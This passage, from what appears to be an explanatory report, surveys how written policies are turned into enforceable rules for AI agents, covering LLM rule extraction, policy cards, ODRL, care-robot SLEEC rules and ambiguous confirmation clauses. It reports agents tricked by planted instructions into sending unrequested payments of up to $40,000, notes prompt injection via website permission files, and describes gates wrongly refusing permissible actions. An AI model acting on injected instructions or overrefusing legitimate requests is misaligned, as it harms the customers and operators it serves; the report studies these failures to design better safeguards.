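Results were better in a separate comparison of models, where GPT-5-mini with the fault-finding and repair steps reached a coverage of 0.94 and a similarity of 0.56 for requirements and 0.43 for conditions. The score for exceptions was 0.93, probably because most rules have none and two empty fields count as a match. With GPT-4o-mini, coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after the repair steps, and the similarity of requirements fell from 0.40 to 0.27, although Datla and colleagues say that the steps improved coverage for both models they tried.

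They also list recurring failures. The pipeline drops or softens qualifiers, as GPT-3.5 did with contracts, and assigns a rule to the wrong actor when the right one is named in another clause. It handles nested exceptions and negations poorly, as well as conditions stated outside the passage. It can also fail to distinguish "may", "should" and "shall", so an operator can't rely on the records to separate permissions from duties.

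### Three rules in an assistant

Datla and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour by adding three HIPAA rules to an assistant as filters on its replies. One banned the use of genetic information in insurance underwriting. They tried 60 prompts, of which 20 were ordinary, 20 disguised a forbidden request and 20 combined several requests. A language model judged that the assistant broke a rule in 34% of cases without the filters and 5% with them. On the disguised prompts, the rate fell from 58% to 8%.

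The judge compared each reply with the extracted rule rather than with HIPAA, so a rule that misread the law could have scored just as well. The test covered three of the 77 HIPAA rules, all from the minority that software can check from inputs and outputs. Datla and colleagues don't report how often the filters blocked acceptable replies.

### Writing the card first

In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes that people write an agent's rules directly as a JSON file that accompanies the deployed agent. Each action rule specifies a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. Other parts of the card list obligations, logging requirements and links to laws and standards.

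| Part of the card | Example | Nearest norm type |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | Make a low-risk payment | Authorisation |
| Deny rule | Pay a sanctioned party | Prohibition |
| Escalation rule | Make a high-risk payment after a supervisor approves it | Authorisation, which the supervisor has the power to bring into force |
| Obligation | Record the customer's consent | Commitment |
| Exception | Override a triage rule at a remote clinic for 12 hours, with two people's approval | Power to suspend a rule |
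| Evidence | Log the risk score and the result of the identity check | None; it supports later checks |

The card also lists critical failures, such as a transfer without an identity check, that trigger an immediate review. The review resembles a sanction, but it applies to the deployment rather than to a party to a norm.

### Payments that no rule covers

Mavračić's main example is a bank's payments agent. In simplified form, three of its rules are:

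```
allow      if identity check passed and risk < 0.70
           and device trust >= 0.5 and no sanctions hit
           and amount <= 2000 and payee is not new

escalate   if risk >= 0.70 or device trust < 0.5
           or (payee is new and amount >= 1000)
           or location does not match
           or sanctions score is at least 0.6 but below 0.8

deny       if identity check not passed or sanctions hit
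           or account flagged for money laundering
           or tampering check failed
```

The payments below have no warning signs except those stated. The amounts are in pounds because the agent uses a British payment system.

| Payment | Allow | Escalate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 to a known payee | yes | no | no |
| £1,500 to a new payee | no | yes | no |
| £400 to a new payee | no | no | no |
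| £2,500 to a known payee | no | no | no |
| £400 to a known payee, location does not match | yes | yes | no |
| £400 to a known payee, account flagged | yes | no | yes |

None of the three rules covers the third and fourth payments. Mavračić's paper prints only selected rules, and the full card in his public repository may cover these payments. If it doesn't, the card needs a default. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), in which people also write permissions and prohibitions directly, includes a default-deny setting.

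Each of the last two payments matches two rules with different effects. A gate in which refusals override permissions would handle the flagged account correctly. To handle the location mismatch, the gate would also need escalations to override permissions. Mavračić says a card can set an order of precedence, but his paper gives none for these rules.

Mavračić's validator checks that the required fields exist, that dates are in order and that the card requires consistent evidence. None of the checks he describes compares the rules' conditions, so a card can pass with gaps and conflicts in its rules.

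He reports that example cards for banking, clinical triage and military planning pass validation, which shows that one format can hold rules from different fields. He doesn't measure how an agent behaves with a card, or how accurately or quickly people write cards. He leaves translating cards into languages a gate can run, such as Cedar or Rego, to future work. He also suggests that agents could read and enforce their own cards, which would again leave enforcement to the model.

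### ODRL's permissions and duties

Machine-readable permissions predate AI agents. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines the Open Digital Rights Language, a web standard for stating how others may use data and media. Its rules are permissions, prohibitions and duties, which correspond roughly to authorisations, prohibitions and commitments. An assigner issues a rule to an assignee, which can be an agent. An author can also specify a second duty that applies if a party fails to fulfil the first duty, which is close to a sanction. ODRL has no separate rule type for powers.

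A permission can depend on performing a duty. In a draft from W3C (2016), Alice must pay €5 to get permission to play a file. By default, the draft leaves the time for performing a duty unspecified, so a program couldn't tell when Alice was late. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, argue that software can't automatically check compliance with ODRL because the language has no formal semantics, although other researchers have proposed some. Their own format specifies the event that starts a duty and the event that ends the time for performing it. For example, a driver who enters Milan's restricted zone between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay €5 before midnight.

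ODRL also does not specify who carries out a duty. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested a duty to anonymise names in trade certificates. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when only the prompt stated the duty, and in none when software turned the duty into a filter on the tool's results. The filter worked on named fields, so it failed in all seven measurable cases where a protected value appeared somewhere else, such as in free text.

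Language models can also write ODRL from prose. *AgentODRL* (Zhong, Huang and Du, 2025) tested this on 770 policies that a model had generated from 70 originals. With the standard's vocabulary as a guide, GPT-4.1 scored 94.5 out of 100 for meaning on simple policies but 76.2 on policies whose clauses refer to one another, such as a Chinese law in which one article sets a fine for violating another. It scored 96.4 on these policies when it checked its output against a list of key points from a smaller model trained for the task. In a separate test with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, copying the referenced text into the clause before writing the ODRL raised the score from 77.7 to 82.0. Language models produced both the scores and the lists of points used in scoring, so the scores measure agreement between models rather than with a human reader.

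### Permission files on websites

Website owners can publish rules for agents that other people run. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) specifies a file called `agent-permissions.json` with two kinds of rule. Resource rules govern actions on parts of a page, for example by allowing at most ten clicks an hour on the "Post" button. Software that controls the agent's browser can enforce these rules. Action guidelines are written in English, and one example bans direct messages to users but makes an exception for site administrators.

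An agent's developer can ignore the file, and a malicious site could use the guidelines for prompt injection. Marro and colleagues built a tool that generates the file from plain-English policies, but they report no error rate for it and no figures on adoption or compliance. *IntentWeb AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) proposes a similar file that also covers risk levels and consent requirements, but it is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard.

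### Choosing between extraction and a card

Extracting rules from the four governance documents cost about $20, while Datla and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 8 minutes per rule implies 32 to 51 hours of human work. But most of the extracted rules are useless to a gate. Someone writing a policy card by hand can start from the agent's tools and look for the clauses that apply to each one. This takes far fewer rules but may miss a clause that nobody thought to connect with a tool.

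A card avoids extraction errors, but its author still has to interpret the document. In the AI Act example, a lawyer would have to decide what counts as adequate proof that other data wouldn't work. If the author makes that decision while filling in a field, other people may not notice it.

The card and the document can also stop matching. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days on its website but nobody updates the card, the gate will refuse refunds that the shop has promised. Mavračić records each card's version and a checksum, a short code that changes with the file, but these only detect changes to the card. The shop could also store a checksum of each source clause in the document and review a rule whenever its clause changes.

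Even that would miss some changes. In Lee and Lee's example, a rule protects every field with a certain sensitivity label. If someone relabels the consignee's name as public, the rule no longer protects it, although neither the document nor the rule has changed. Software that compared old and new policy text let all six such edits through. The shop would therefore also need to review changes to the labels and data that its rules use.

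The operator must also decide which version governs when they differ. The shop could honour the 45 days on its website in any dispute with a customer, but have the gate follow the card until an employee corrects the card. The shop would then need a way for someone to issue the refunds that the gate wrongly refused.

An operator can combine the methods by having software draft a card for a person to correct. Lee and Lee would let an agent write such a draft but never publish it, because publishing it would let the agent set its own limits. They warn that reviewers who receive too many drafts start approving them without reading closely, and propose capping how many high-risk changes one person may review in a given period.

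## Vague clauses: a speed limit and a confirmation rule

Anyone who fills in a policy card or corrects a drafted rule has to decide what the source clause means. The clause may be vague, ambiguous or missing a detail, and each problem needs a different response from the operator.

The shop's sentence about being reasonable with late returns is vague because no exact line separates acceptable returns from those that are too late. The owner can give examples to narrow the range of doubtful returns, but some will remain.

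"The agent may refund orders up to $200" is ambiguous because the limit could apply to the order's value or to the refund amount. The sentence also leaves out whether the $200 includes delivery. An order of $190 plus $15 for delivery is over the limit if delivery counts and within it otherwise. This second problem arises because the policy's author didn't consider delivery, not because any of the words has two meanings.

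The owner probably knows which reading of the limit she intended, and she can decide about delivery charges in a minute. But if a translator asks her which late returns are reasonable, she can't give a complete answer in advance, because she would want to know the circumstances of each one.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's best-known example of an unclear rule is one that forbids vehicles in a park. In a 1958 passage reprinted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, he wrote that general words need "a core of settled meaning" and will also have a penumbra of debatable cases. A car is in the core of "vehicle", while bicycles and roller skates are in the penumbra.

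Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). However smoothly a rule works in ordinary cases, at some point its application will be uncertain. Guidelines for interpretation reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

Hart thought that better drafting couldn't solve the problem either. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars and buses, but they never weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car. When one appears, somebody has to make that choice for the first time.

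Open texture can therefore affect a clause that has caused no trouble for years. The word "order" in the shop's policy is clear until the shop starts selling subscriptions to a $20 monthly box. A year's subscription exceeds the $200 limit if it counts as one $240 order, but not if each box counts as a separate order.

The legal theorist Lon Fuller objected that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. If Fuller was right, a gate that checks only the rule's conditions will sometimes be wrong even in core cases. The customer whom the shop charged twice may be an example. Her order is six weeks old, which is plainly more than 30 days, but the gate's refusal is still a mistake.

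### A speed limit in code

A speed limit seems unambiguous, because a car is either over it or not. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which they presented in 2013 and later published as a chapter of *Robot Law*. They gave 52 programmers a record of the same hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a Practical Ethics blog post about the experiment. Working alone, each programmer wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets.

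Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks for the task. They worked with speeds from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and a separate, hand-made file of speed limits. One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another had to implement its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

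The same drive could produce anything from no tickets to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, or about one every eight seconds, while the group that followed the law's intent issued one. The driver had rarely exceeded the 55 mph limit, and never by more than 10 mph.

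The gap between 498 and one exists partly because the researchers asked the two groups for different things. But neither group's instructions explained how to count. Suppose a car records its speed once a second, giving readings of 54, 56, 57, 56, 55, 56 and 54 mph.

| What the program tickets | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 mph | 4 |
| Every unbroken stretch above 55 mph | 2 |
| Every journey with a reading above 55 mph | 1 |
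| Only speeds above 60 mph | 0 |

A 55 mph speed limit doesn't specify what counts as one offence or how much speeding to ignore. Before automation, police practice settled both. An officer with a speed gun stops a driver once, and most officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they issue a ticket. The law never needed to state this, so a program that follows only the written rule leaves it out.

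The rule may need some tolerance to be fair. Practical Ethics notes that hills pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit. A program without a tolerance would ticket a driver who was doing everything she could to comply. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want their own programs to monitor their driving, they overwhelmingly said no.

The students had no legal training, and all worked on a single drive. A later experiment suggests that adding a lawyer to the team is not enough, though a lawyer might have noticed the missing decisions. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that advises members of the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and the other six each paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

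Most of the resulting tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. This happened even on teams with a legal expert, and the participants didn't recognise the errors in their own tools. Practising bankruptcy lawyers might have done better than law students, but involving someone from the legal department doesn't guarantee that an operator's rule is right.

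### One "yes" or several

The confirmation clause in the airline and retail policies raises a similar counting problem. It requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" from the customer before changing anything. Suppose a customer wants to cancel two bookings and add a bag to a third. The agent lists all three changes, the customer says "yes", and the agent makes three calls.

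If each change needs its own confirmation, the "yes" covers only the first call, and the other two are violations. If one confirmation covers everything the agent listed, there are no violations. A program can apply either reading, so this part of the clause is ambiguous rather than vague.

Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, measured violations under both readings. The table gives violations as a share of the calls that changed the database.

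| | One "yes" per action | One "yes" per announced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, gate | 6.9% | 5.3% |

Each row counts the same calls in the same conversations. Without a gate, about 104 of the 234 airline violations and 105 of the 188 retail violations no longer count as violations if one "yes" can cover a batch. The gate reduces violations on both readings, but its measured benefit is smaller on the second. The airline rate falls by a factor of 14 instead of 26, and the retail rate by a factor of 2.6 instead of 4.5.

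How the confirmation rule is read can also change a conclusion. If the rule requires one confirmation per action, the gate raises the share of retail runs that pass without a violation by 6.8 percentage points, which is statistically significant. If it requires one per batch, the gain is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues believe the policy's wording supports one confirmation per action, and their gate enforces that reading. It requires a new "yes" even when the agent retries a failed change. They reason that an agent retrying on its own can drift far from what the customer approved.

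The case for the batch reading is that the customer has already heard all three changes and agreed to them, so asking her three times adds little if the agent does exactly what it listed. The stricter reading also leads to refusals that may be unnecessary. Yu and colleagues examined 109 calls that their gate would have refused in runs that passed the benchmark, and a frontier language model classified 57 of them as permissible. In 48 of those 57, the model treated one "yes" as covering the whole batch.

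An operator could also choose a rule between the two, in which one "yes" covers several calls but each call must match an item on the list. FORGE's retail rules do something similar by comparing the agent's proposal with the call's arguments.

### An audit of 160 calls

Yu and colleagues also checked the hand-written rules they had used to count violations. They drew 80 calls from each domain, 30 that the rules had marked as violations and 50 marked as compliant. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge each call from the full conversation up to that point, without showing it the rules or how the rules had marked the call.

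The model agreed with the rules on 50.0% of the calls when it had the whole policy, and on 51.6% when it had only the clauses that the rules covered. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.01 in the first test and 0.02 in the second.

These figures seem to show serious faults in the rules, the model or both. To find out which, Yu and colleagues checked the 77 disagreements from the second test against the recorded tool results.

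| Source of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| Whether one "yes" covers several changes | 24 |
| Whether the agent had listed the details properly before the "yes" | 19 |
| The judging model was wrong about something the record settles | 30 |
| The hand-written rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

The first two rows, which both concern the confirmation clause, make up the 43 disagreements about interpretation. The question about batches is the ambiguity described above, but the question about listing details is vague because the policy doesn't define how much detail is enough. An agent might give the price of each bag, for example, or only the number of bags. Yu and colleagues left this requirement out of their rules because they saw no way for a program to check it.

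The model's 30 errors were often elementary. In four cases it classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as past the 24-hour deadline for cancelling. In seven it rejected a cabin change because the customer might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight was still to come. It also approved six miscalculated baggage charges.

In the second test, the model returned a verdict on 159 calls and agreed with the rules on 82 of them. Correcting the model's 30 errors would raise that to 112, or 70%. If the operator also settled both questions about confirmation, and the rules and the model followed the answers, they would agree on 155 calls, or 97%. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes with dates and baggage, but it would still have to guess whether the airline wanted one confirmation or three.

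Yu and colleagues classified the disagreements themselves, and they have an interest in showing that their rules are sound. The errors about dates are hard to dispute because they depend on recorded facts. The sample also contained a larger share of calls that the gate flagged as violations than ordinary traffic would, so its agreement rate cannot be applied to all calls.

### Choosing a limit in advance

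The simplest way to fix a vague clause is to make it exact, as when the shop changes "reasonable" to "up to seven days late". Lawyers call this replacing a standard with a rule. A rule, such as a 55 mph limit, sets in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves the details to whoever applies it.

Hart thought that rules work well when one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest. The law can forbid killing by rule because the few facts that change our view of it, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Rules also suit choices where the answer hardly matters as long as everyone uses the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Surden likewise argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that the law is more determinate in some contexts than in others.

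This suggests deciding clause by clause whether to use a rule or a standard. A rule suits the refund limit, because the limit's main purpose is to control how much money the agent can give away. Late returns are harder to write a rule for, because the reason for the delay, the condition of the item and the customer's history can all matter.

An exact limit also determines the outcome in cases that nobody has thought about. Yu and colleagues encountered this when they wrote a policy for a banking agent that forbids changes the account holder didn't request. In most conversations, a person can easily judge whether a change was requested, but the gate needed a condition it could compute. It counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history.

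Yu and colleagues then tested the agent with planted instructions. In 8 of 288 runs, it sent someone in the transaction history a payment the user hadn't asked for, and the gate allowed it. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and the payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 sent in a task where the user had only asked a question.

The best defence of a fixed limit is that people can see it, dispute it and change it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) makes this case about the regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers work and rest. Computers enforce the regulation, but its text is often unclear, so programmers decide what is legal. The paper argues that such laws should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the program itself the official law.

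An operator can revise its policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a law. If the shop decides on seven days, it can put that number in the policy the same afternoon, so that customers, staff and the gate all follow the same rule.

### Comparing separate translations

The operator has to notice that a clause is unclear before choosing a limit or an interpretation. Several people or models can translate the clause separately, and a program can then run every version on the same recorded calls. Where the versions disagree on a call, the operator decides how the clause should apply.

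This would have exposed the problem with the confirmation clause. A version that requires one "yes" per action and a version that requires one per batch give different results on about 104 of the 353 calls that the airline agent made without a gate. The operator would need to read only a few of these calls to see the problem, and could fix it by adding a sentence to the policy.

A gate could also keep both versions for a while and log the calls on which they differ. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) describes s(LAW), a system for legal rules that gives several answers depending on how someone resolves the ambiguities.

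This works only if the translations differ where the clause is unclear. NOMOS takes a vote over five extraction runs, which removes random errors but also discards disagreements that might point to an unclear clause. Extra runs could not have revealed the second reading of the confirmation rule, because a person had already written the code that decides when a confirmation is used up.

Agreement is also weak evidence that a translation is right. The bankruptcy teams could easily have voted for a rule that was too harsh.

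Still, unlike the other remedies, this one lets the operator find unclear clauses before a customer does. It also adds no delay while the agent is working. The main drawbacks are the extra translations and the time someone spends reading the disagreements, some of which will come from ordinary coding mistakes.

### Leaving the decision to a model or a person

Some clauses will stay vague because the operator wants them vague. The shop may prefer to be reasonable about late returns, even if that makes some decisions unpredictable. It then needs someone or something to judge each case.

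A language model can take account of facts that nobody listed in advance, such as a postal strike that a customer mentions. An exact rule can't do that, and a manager can't read every conversation. But letting the model decide everything is risky. In the audit, many of its errors were about dates and charges that ordinary code could have checked. PolicyGuard, which uses a model this way, also has to call it before every change to the database.

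Narrower questions may give more stable answers. In a separate check, Yu and colleagues had a frontier model re-judge 620 retail runs that the benchmark had scored partly on written statements about the conversation, and the result changed in 19 of them (3.1%). Two models can share a mistake, so this check measures consistency rather than accuracy. Still, it suggests that the shop should ask the model something specific, such as whether the customer gave a reason for the delay that was outside her control, and let code calculate how late the return is.

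The law uses standards in a similar way, but courts can clarify them. Hart describes how people must take reasonable care without an official definition of it, and may learn only afterwards from a court that they failed. If later courts treat the decision as a precedent, it clarifies the standard for everyone else. A judging model has no equivalent of the court unless the operator provides one. Someone would have to review a sample of the model's decisions, hear customer complaints and add the corrected cases to its instructions.

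The other option is to send doubtful cases to a person before the agent acts. Hartzog, Conti and two colleagues from the speed-limit experiment later argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers wrote many laws expecting officials to show some leniency, so perfect enforcement makes those laws harsher than intended. They conclude that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve human discretion at another.

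Their argument is about crime and punishment, where a mistake can take away someone's freedom. It is weaker for a shop, because a customer who is refused a refund can complain or go elsewhere. But shops rely on unwritten leniency too. An employee who saw the double charge would have returned the money without asking whether the 30-day rule had an exception.

Referral is slow and expensive, and two managers may decide the same case differently. To refer fewer cases, the shop could have the gate accept returns up to seven days late, refuse those more than a year late, and hold only the rest for a manager. If the manager always accepts returns delayed by a postal strike, the shop can make that a rule and stop referring them.

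Hart describes a similar arrangement, where a legislature requires industries to charge a "fair rate" and a specialist body works out what that means for each industry. The body can hear arguments before it decides, and the legislature can hold back penalties until then. The shop's manager would have much less time, because the customer is waiting in a chat window. The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, since leaving a request on hold has the same effect as refusing it.

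## Clauses with exceptions: care robots, telecom rules and a price limit

An exception overrides a rule that clearly applies, whereas a vague clause leaves people unsure whether the rule applies. An order from 45 days ago is clearly over 30 days old, but the shop's policy still lets its agent refund it if the item was faulty.

Exceptions are easiest to translate when they are in the same sentence as the rule, as in "unless the item was faulty", but some are elsewhere in the document. For example, a later page of the shop's policy might read "Notwithstanding anything above, the agent must not refund display models." A translator that works sentence by sentence would miss the connection with sentence 2. "Notwithstanding" gives its own clause priority over the others, while "subject to" gives the others priority.

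The new sentence also creates an exception to an exception, because a faulty display model loses the protection sentence 2 gave to faulty items. Some exceptions are not written in the policy at all, such as the one a sensible employee would make for the customer the shop charged twice.

### What "unless" leaves open

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, examine the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." The speaker could add, without contradiction, that Ana may still attend remotely from Rome, although most people would conclude from the first sentence that she misses the meeting if she is there. They therefore follow the logician W. V. Quine and define "P unless Q" as "if not Q, then P", which leaves open whether P holds when Q is true.

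Under this definition, sentence 2 forbids late refunds for items that work but does not cover faulty ones. A default-allow gate will still let the agent refund a faulty item late, but a default-deny gate will block the refund unless a separate rule permits it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing "unless" with an if-then-else structure, so the policy writer has to state what happens in both cases.

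### Two ways to encode the refund rule

Sentence 2 can be a single conditional that refuses a refund if the order is over 30 days old and the item is not faulty. It can also be a default, a rule that holds until a stronger one defeats it:

```
r1:  order over 30 days old  =>  refund forbidden
r2:  item faulty             =>  refund permitted
     r2 beats r1
```

Logicians call this kind of reasoning defeasible because a new fact can overturn a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Given only the order's age, a program concludes that the refund is forbidden. It withdraws that conclusion when the fact that the item is faulty is added to its input.

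Both encodings forbid the same late refunds, but they respond differently to changes. The author of the single conditional has to reopen it for each new exception. With defaults, the shop can leave the old rules alone and add the sentence about display models as a new rule with its own priority:

```
r3:  item is a display model =>  refund forbidden
     r3 beats r2
```

All three rules apply to a faulty display model bought 45 days ago. Without the last line, r2 permits the refund, r3 forbids it, and the program can't resolve the conflict. A general principle like "the exception wins" wouldn't help, because r2 and r3 are both exceptions. "The more specific rule wins" fails too, because neither group, faulty items or display models, contains the other.

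Cedar has no such priorities, because a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The table compares the two approaches for a 45-day-old order, with r1, r2 and r3 as separate rules in each.

| Item | Rules that apply | Verdict with priorities | Verdict if "forbid" always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, not a display model | r1 | refuse | refuse |
| Faulty, not a display model | r1, r2 | allow | refuse |
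| Faulty display model | r1, r2, r3 | refuse | refuse |

Cedar returns the wrong verdict for the second row because a separate permit rule can't create an exception to a prohibition. The policy writer has to put "unless faulty" inside the forbid rule, which makes all three verdicts correct. This becomes tedious when an exception applies to several prohibitions. To let the agent refund duplicate payments, the shop would have to edit both the late-order rule and the display-model rule, and remember to include the exception in any prohibition it adds later.

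In return, Cedar's failures cost a shop less. If the policy author forgets an exception, the gate refuses a valid refund instead of paying an invalid one. With priorities, a badly written permission can override a ban in another part of the policy. For example, the permission in r2 is meant only to cancel r1. If it also overrides the $200 limit, it is too broad and would allow refunds on faulty $500 items.

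### Exceptions inside a care robot's rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules contain their own exceptions, as Cedar requires for prohibitions. They are meant for machines such as care robots. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they control how a machine responds to particular situations rather than its overall goals. People write them by hand, often in groups that include lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users.

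Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In plainer words than the original notation, two of them are:

```
R2  when the smoke alarm sounds
    then call for help within 2 minutes

R3  when the person is lying on the floor
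    then call for help within 4 minutes
    unless the person does not assent
    then make no call for 4 minutes
```

In the rule language, the fall is an event called `HumanOnFloor`, and the person's assent is a condition called `humanAssents`, which the robot can check. The word "when" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" introduces the response, and "within" sets the time limit. The "unless" part of R3 replaces a commitment to call for help with a temporary ban on calling, out of respect for the person's wishes. An exception can also omit the response, in which case the rule doesn't apply. The shop needs this form for r2, which cancels the ban on late refunds without granting a new permission.

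A rule can have several exceptions in a row. In an example that Troquard and colleagues analyse, a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. They compile this into three conditionals that can't conflict:

| The user has asked and is | The robot's duty |
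|---|---|
| dressed | Open the curtains |
| undressed but not highly distressed | Keep them closed and explain |
| undressed and highly distressed | Open the curtains |

The order of the exceptions sets their priority here, but it can be read in more than one way. Suppose the shop writes "Refund on request, unless the order is over 30 days old, in which case offer store credit, unless the item is a display model, in which case refuse."

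If a customer returns a display model after 10 days, the translation by Troquard and colleagues would allow a refund, because it counts a later exception only when the earlier ones also hold. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost exception takes precedence, so the shop would refuse the refund. English allows both readings, so two compilers could produce opposite results even if neither has a bug.

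### A fall, a fire and a person who can't answer

R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose the person falls at 10:00 and doesn't want the robot to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds at 10:01. R2 requires a call by 10:03, but R3 forbids any call until 10:04. Calinescu and colleagues describe software that finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal model and searching for sequences of events in which the robot can't obey both.

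They resolve this one by shortening the ban in R3 from four minutes to one. The robot can then always meet the fire deadline, but the change weakens the person's right to refuse help when there is no fire, because after one minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against their wishes. Giving R2 priority over R3 would have kept the four-minute ban except in a fire. Calinescu and colleagues mention such a priority when they describe how to build the robot, but the revised rules don't include it.

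R3 has a worse problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so "not humanAssents" is true and the robot is forbidden to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues add a `userResponsive` condition, which limits the ban to people who can respond. The robot then needs a way to tell whether a person is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. Their later description of the robot's guardrail omits this condition and blocks the call unless the person assents, so a robot built from that description would again be unable to call for help when someone is unconscious.

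The software cannot identify purposes that nobody has written down. It can detect this missing exception only if someone has already specified that the robot must be able to call for help when a person is unresponsive. In that case, it reports that the rules make this impossible.

Software can also find redundant rules. By the definition in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a rule is redundant if removing it allows no new behaviour. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give an example with three rules, each of which excludes users who are undressed or makes no difference to them:

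- When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes.
- When the user asks, the robot signals that it will open the curtains.
- When the robot signals, it opens the curtains within 20 minutes.

The 30-minute rule is redundant because a robot that follows the other two rules always meets the 30-minute deadline. The program shows this by searching for a sequence of events that obeys the other two rules but breaks this one, and finding none. If the last rule allowed 40 minutes, the 30-minute rule would no longer be redundant.

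Redundant rules can make a new exception useless. If someone adds "unless the user is asleep" to the 30-minute rule alone, the other two rules still require the robot to open the curtains.

Feng and colleagues applied their checks to nine systems with 233 rules and reported 62 issues. The rules contained 111 exceptions, 39 of them in the 31 rules for a robot that helps people dress. The study shows that the checks find real problems, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders could use them easily, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper.

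### Telecom complaints in defeasible logic

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested whether language models could write default rules from the complaint-handling part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. Defeasible deontic logic labels each conclusion as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and can list which rules override others.

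The researchers had a model split the text into short passages, then gave other models step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 44 passages from other parts of the code. They compared the output for 22 test passages with 52 rules written by experts.

| Model and set-up | Rules written | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and condition | Share of expert rules fully matched |
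|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 30 | 29 | 56% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 45 | 41 | 36 | 69% |

Even the best set-ups failed to match 16 of the 52 expert rules. In this comparison, the models correctly labelled every rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition, but they had more trouble with conditions. Some rules had too many conditions, others had too few, and some joined alternatives with "and" instead of "or". These mistakes are serious for exceptions, because an exception with an extra condition may never apply.

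Exceptions that depend on another clause were especially difficult for the models. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. The models wrote conditions such as "clause (c) complied", but when they translated clause (c) itself, they never produced a rule that made this condition true, so the permission was well formed but could never take effect. Giving the models the names they had used before led them to reuse those names in the wrong places.

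The study didn't test priorities. Horner and colleagues left them out because the passages contained few, but the clause about closing complaints needs one in the form that they prefer:

```
complaint                     =>  must not close
complaint, customer consents  =>  may close
```

When a customer consents, both rules apply. In this logic, a program can prove a conclusion only if it can defeat every applicable rule for the opposite, so without a priority between the two rules, it can prove neither conclusion. The company could then close the complaint under a default-allow gate but not under a default-deny gate.

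One model wrote a longer ban that applied only if the customer hadn't consented and the company hadn't complied with any of the three clauses. The translation has no priorities between rules, so the ban works only with these extra conditions, which Horner and colleagues criticised as unnecessary.

One of the worked examples in their best prompt also mishandles an exception. The clause forbids disclosing personal information about a complaint unless managing the complaint with the industry ombudsman requires it or the customer expressly consents. The example turns the ombudsman exception into an obligation to disclose, but the clause only lifts the ban in that case. The company may well have a duty to disclose under another rule.

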